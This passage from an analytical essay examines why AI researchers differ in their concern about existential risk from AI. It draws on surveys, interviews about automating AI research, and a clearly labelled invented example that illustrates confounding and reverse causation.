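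Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, which would favour the movement explanation, since the movements developed and spread many of these ideas. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking people overstate the risks was a weak −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. About a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge. They know the vocabulary because of their work, and many probably chose that work because they were already worried.

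An experiment within the survey avoids this problem. Field had each respondent read a short passage chosen at random from Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's 2000 essay, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose very slightly after the reading, but too little to distinguish from chance. Fewer than thirty people read each passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but reading a few pages evidently doesn't persuade most experts right away.

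Longer conversations may be more persuasive. In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. Those who had heard of AI alignment were a little more likely to call the argument valid. But about 30 people who had never heard of alignment also called it valid, so the argument can persuade technologists who have had no contact with the movements.

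When Gates wrote to the interviewees five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, and some may have answered out of politeness. Yet nobody in that 15% had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. Those who were interested mostly wanted to know about specific technical problems close to their own work. This supports the part of the movement explanation that concerns jobs and projects, because it suggests that someone can accept the argument and still have nothing to work on.

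The interviews also suggest that researchers divide most clearly over whether and when AI will match human abilities. Those who thought it never would rarely worried about it, and those who expected it sooner were more interested in working on alignment. That fits the experience explanation best, if what they had seen AI do led them to expect rapid progress. But interest in the danger could also come first, since someone who finds it gripping may pay more attention to each new advance.

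### Inside the leading companies

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews from August and September 2025 about using AI to do AI research. Twenty interviewees counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The interviewees' reactions differed by workplace. All those at leading AI companies said that colleagues regularly discussed such scenarios, and several said their leaders encouraged it. The academics were more sceptical and had often given the subject little thought. One said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

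A former company researcher attributed the difference to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". People inside the companies remember the objections their colleagues made two years ago and have seen those objections fail. This supports the experience explanation well, but the same interviews also contain evidence for two others, selection and self-interest. Some company researchers said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, and some sceptics said that companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

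Colleagues also influence how worried a researcher is. People tend to take an idea seriously if their colleagues discuss it, and to keep quiet about it if their colleagues would laugh. A researcher could therefore become more worried just by moving from a university to an AI company, or less worried by moving the other way.

There are too few interviews to settle how much each of these factors matters. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 accepted, ten of whom came through personal recommendations or contacts from MATS, an AI safety fellowship. The larger surveys found no gap between industry and academia. In the AI Impacts data, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both, and Karanam reports that the share of researchers most worried about existential risk was also similar. But "industry" includes many people who work on advertising or medical imaging, so the overall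 figures could hide a real difference at five or so leading companies.

### A thousand invented engineers

None of these surveys covered both childhood reading and contact with a movement, so the following numbers are invented to illustrate what such a survey could show. Suppose 100 of 1,000 engineers are worried about AI. Of those 100, 85 read science fiction when young and 60 have had contact with a movement such as the rationalist community. Of the other 900, 615 read science fiction when young and 45 have had contact with such a movement.

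Contact with a movement predicts worry far better than reading science fiction does. Of the 105 engineers who have met a movement, 60 (57%) are worried, compared with 40 of the other 895 (4.5%). Of the 700 who read science fiction, 85 (12%) are worried, compared with 15 of the 300 who don't (5%). Readers make up 85% of the worried, but most engineers read science fiction, including 68% of the unworried.

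These rates don't show what caused the worry. Perhaps curious people are more likely both to read science fiction and to take strange arguments seriously. Suppose that half of 1,000 engineers are unusually curious, and that 18% of them worry about AI, compared with 2% of the rest, whatever they have read. Suppose also that 444 of the 500 curious engineers read science fiction, compared with 256 of the other 500. Then 12% of readers and 5% of non-readers will worry, even though the books had no effect.

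Faulty memory could produce the same pattern. If 15 of the 85 worried readers first read Asimov after joining the field, through colleagues, but remember reading him earlier, they should be counted as non-readers. That would leave 70 worried people among 685 readers (10.2%) and 30 among 315 non-readers (9.5%), removing nearly all of the difference.

Reverse causation is a bigger problem for the movements, because worried people seek out others who share their concern. If 40 of the 60 worried engineers were already worried before they met a movement, then 65 people were unworried when they met one, and it changed the minds of at most 20 of them, or 31%. If all 60 were already worried, the movements changed nobody's mind. Researchers can allow for this by asking people what they think before they hear the argument, as the survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*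 (2026) did with the audience of a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author.

Finally, the books may have led people to the movements, or made them easier to persuade once they got there. The table gives the number of worried engineers in each group under each explanation, with the same totals as before.

| | Fiction leads people to a movement | Fiction makes people receptive |
|---|---|---|
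| Met a movement, read science fiction | 58 of 102 (57%) | 53 of 74 (72%) |
| Met a movement, didn't read it | 2 of 3 | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| No movement, read science fiction | 27 of 598 (4.5%) | 32 of 626 (5.1%) |
| No movement, didn't read it | 13 of 297 (4.4%) | 8 of 269 (3.0%) |

In the left-hand column, nearly 15% of the readers met a movement, compared with 1% of the non-readers. Reading made no difference to worry among those who never met one, so the movements account for almost the whole gap between 12% and 5%. But few of the readers who met a movement would have done so without the books. A researcher who compared only people with the same exposure to the movements would wrongly conclude that science fiction was irrelevant.

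In the right-hand column, readers and non-readers were equally likely to meet a movement, but the readers who did were about three times as likely to be worried. The strongest form of the shared-background explanation predicts this pattern. A survey that published only the separate totals for reading and for movements couldn't distinguish this pattern from the other.
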